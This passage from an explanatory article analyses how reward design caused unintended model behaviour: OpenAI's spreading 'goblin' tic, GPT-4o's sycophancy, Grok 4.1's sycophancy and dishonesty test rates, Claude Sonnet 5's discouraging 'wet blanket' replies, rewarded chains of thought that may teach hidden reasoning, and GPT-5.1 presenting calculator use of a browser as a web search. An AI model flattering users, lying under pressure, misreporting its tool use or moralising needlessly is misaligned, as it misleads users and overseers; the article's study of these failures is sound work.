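The habit could also pass from one training stage to another through reused data. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example responses, some of which OpenAI takes from its own models' output. After reinforcement learning made mentions of goblins more common, they appeared in these examples too, and training on them made the model still more likely to mention goblins. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics,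 but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

### What removed the goblins

After OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned the creatures less often. Retiring the personality removed the instructions that had produced most of the goblin mentions, but it did not retrain the model. OpenAI never offered the Nerdy personality with GPT-5.5, yet that model mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4. Its training had started before OpenAI found the cause, so the increase could have come from the reward, the reused examples or both.

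For GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI added an instruction to suppress mentions of the creatures. It also published a command that deletes this instruction for users who want to "let the creatures run free", which suggests that the habit was still present in the network. As a more lasting remedy, OpenAI removed the reward from training and filtered out examples that contained the creature words. It gives no figures for a model trained entirely after those changes, so we can't tell from its account how well they worked.

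### A conflict between rewards and a gap between them

According to OpenAI, two rewards favoured different replies in the GPT-4o case, and the update shifted the balance between them. A lower weight on the user ratings could have restored the balance. The right weight would be hard to choose in advance, because a reward's influence on training also depends on how much its scores vary between responses.

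OpenAI's other rewards probably did not counteract the Nerdy reward's bonus for words like "goblin" and "gremlin". An explanation of a software bug is equally correct whether or not it calls the bug a gremlin, so the rewards for correctness and helpfulness presumably did not depend on the word. This is an inference, because OpenAI does not discuss how its other rewards scored these responses. If it is right, a lower weight on the Nerdy reward might have slowed the habit but would not have removed the incentive, because even a very small bonus can decide between responses that otherwise score the same. Removing the incentive would have required a scorer that did not favour these words, or another reward that penalised repeating them.

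The two bonuses also differ in how well they served their purpose. The Nerdy reward added a requirement for playful language, which goblin metaphors arguably met. The reward failed because the behaviour became repetitive and spread to users who had not asked for it. The ratings reward was supposed to make ChatGPT more useful to the people rating it, but it seems to have contributed to replies that they liked but that served them badly. GPT-4o's results on mathematics and coding do not show this problem, because the model became less honest and OpenAI's release tests did not measure that part of its job.

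### Similar changes at xAI and Anthropic

xAI reported a comparable pattern in November 2025 but did not explain it. *Grok 4.1* (2025), the launch announcement for a chat model, describes using other AI models as judges to train the model's style, personality, helpfulness and alignment. Grok 4.1 ranked first on a public leaderboard based on blind votes, where its predecessor, Grok 4, had ranked 33rd. In xAI's blind comparisons, users preferred Grok 4.1 to the previous production model 64.78% of the time.

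xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) gives the results of two tests of honesty. The sycophancy test offers the model a wrong answer and measures how often it agrees. The dishonesty test puts the model under pressure to lie and measures how often it contradicts beliefs that it states elsewhere.

| Model | Sycophancy | Dishonesty |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 7% | 43% |
| Grok 4.1, reasoning first | 19% | 49% |
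| Grok 4.1, answering directly | 23% | 46% |

The sycophancy rate more than doubled even though xAI had trained Grok 4.1 to be less sycophantic and reports that this training worked. xAI presumably means that the rate would have been even higher without the training. The rewards for style and personality are an obvious possible cause, given the GPT-4o case, but xAI does not connect them with the increase, and the models may differ in many other ways.

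Claude Sonnet 5, a model from Anthropic, changed in the opposite direction. Anthropic found that it was much less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gave slightly more "wet blanket" responses, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising. A reward that penalises flattery could plausibly have both effects, since a response that refuses to praise a plan and one that criticises it too harshly may get similar scores. But the fact that both changes occurred together does not establish that one caused the other.

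Anthropic has also reported applying rewards to text it had not meant to score. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* discusses the company's disclosure that a technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function during the training of Claude Mythos. A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before its answer, and rewarding it may teach the model to hide its reasons. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. This differs from the goblin case, in which OpenAI applied the reward where it intended and the behaviour then spread.

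### What outsiders cannot check

Neither of OpenAI's investigations includes the reward weights or the results of an ablation (a training run that leaves out one component to measure its effect). Without these, outsiders cannot calculate how far the April update shifted the balance, or tell whether the ratings reward would have caused sycophancy without the other changes. The controlled experiments in games and mathematics are much smaller, but most include at least a comparison run without the bonus.

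OpenAI also does not explain how the scorers worked. Users had not rated the new responses that GPT-4o wrote during training, so a trained network presumably predicted how users would rate them, but OpenAI does not say so. It does not say whether the Nerdy scorer was a preference model or a language model following written instructions. The remedy would differ, because a designer can reword an instruction but would have to retrain a preference model on different comparisons.

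Published cases are also a biased sample, because developers can report only the failures they notice. According to the AI newsletter Interconnects, weird models are common during development, and it can be very hard to tell what is wrong with them. Averages can hide a problem that affects only some conversations. Willison quotes a 2026 analysis in which Anthropic found sycophantic behaviour in 38% of Claude's conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, although it was less common overall.

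Anthropic is setting up a regular process for publishing what it learns about its models' behaviour, in addition to the system cards (safety reports) it releases with new models. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last response and has the new model write a replacement. OpenAI then searches the replacements for unwanted behaviour. For 20 known types of unwanted behaviour, the estimated rates typically differed from the rates after release by a factor of 1.5, although the largest errors were around tenfold. The method cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages.

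Such a search can miss even common behaviour if nobody counts it as a failure. OpenAI studied about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and identified only one new form of misalignment, in which GPT-5.1 used a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a web search. Mentions of goblins became more common during the same months, but the search was for misaligned behaviour, and these mentions were not classed as misaligned.
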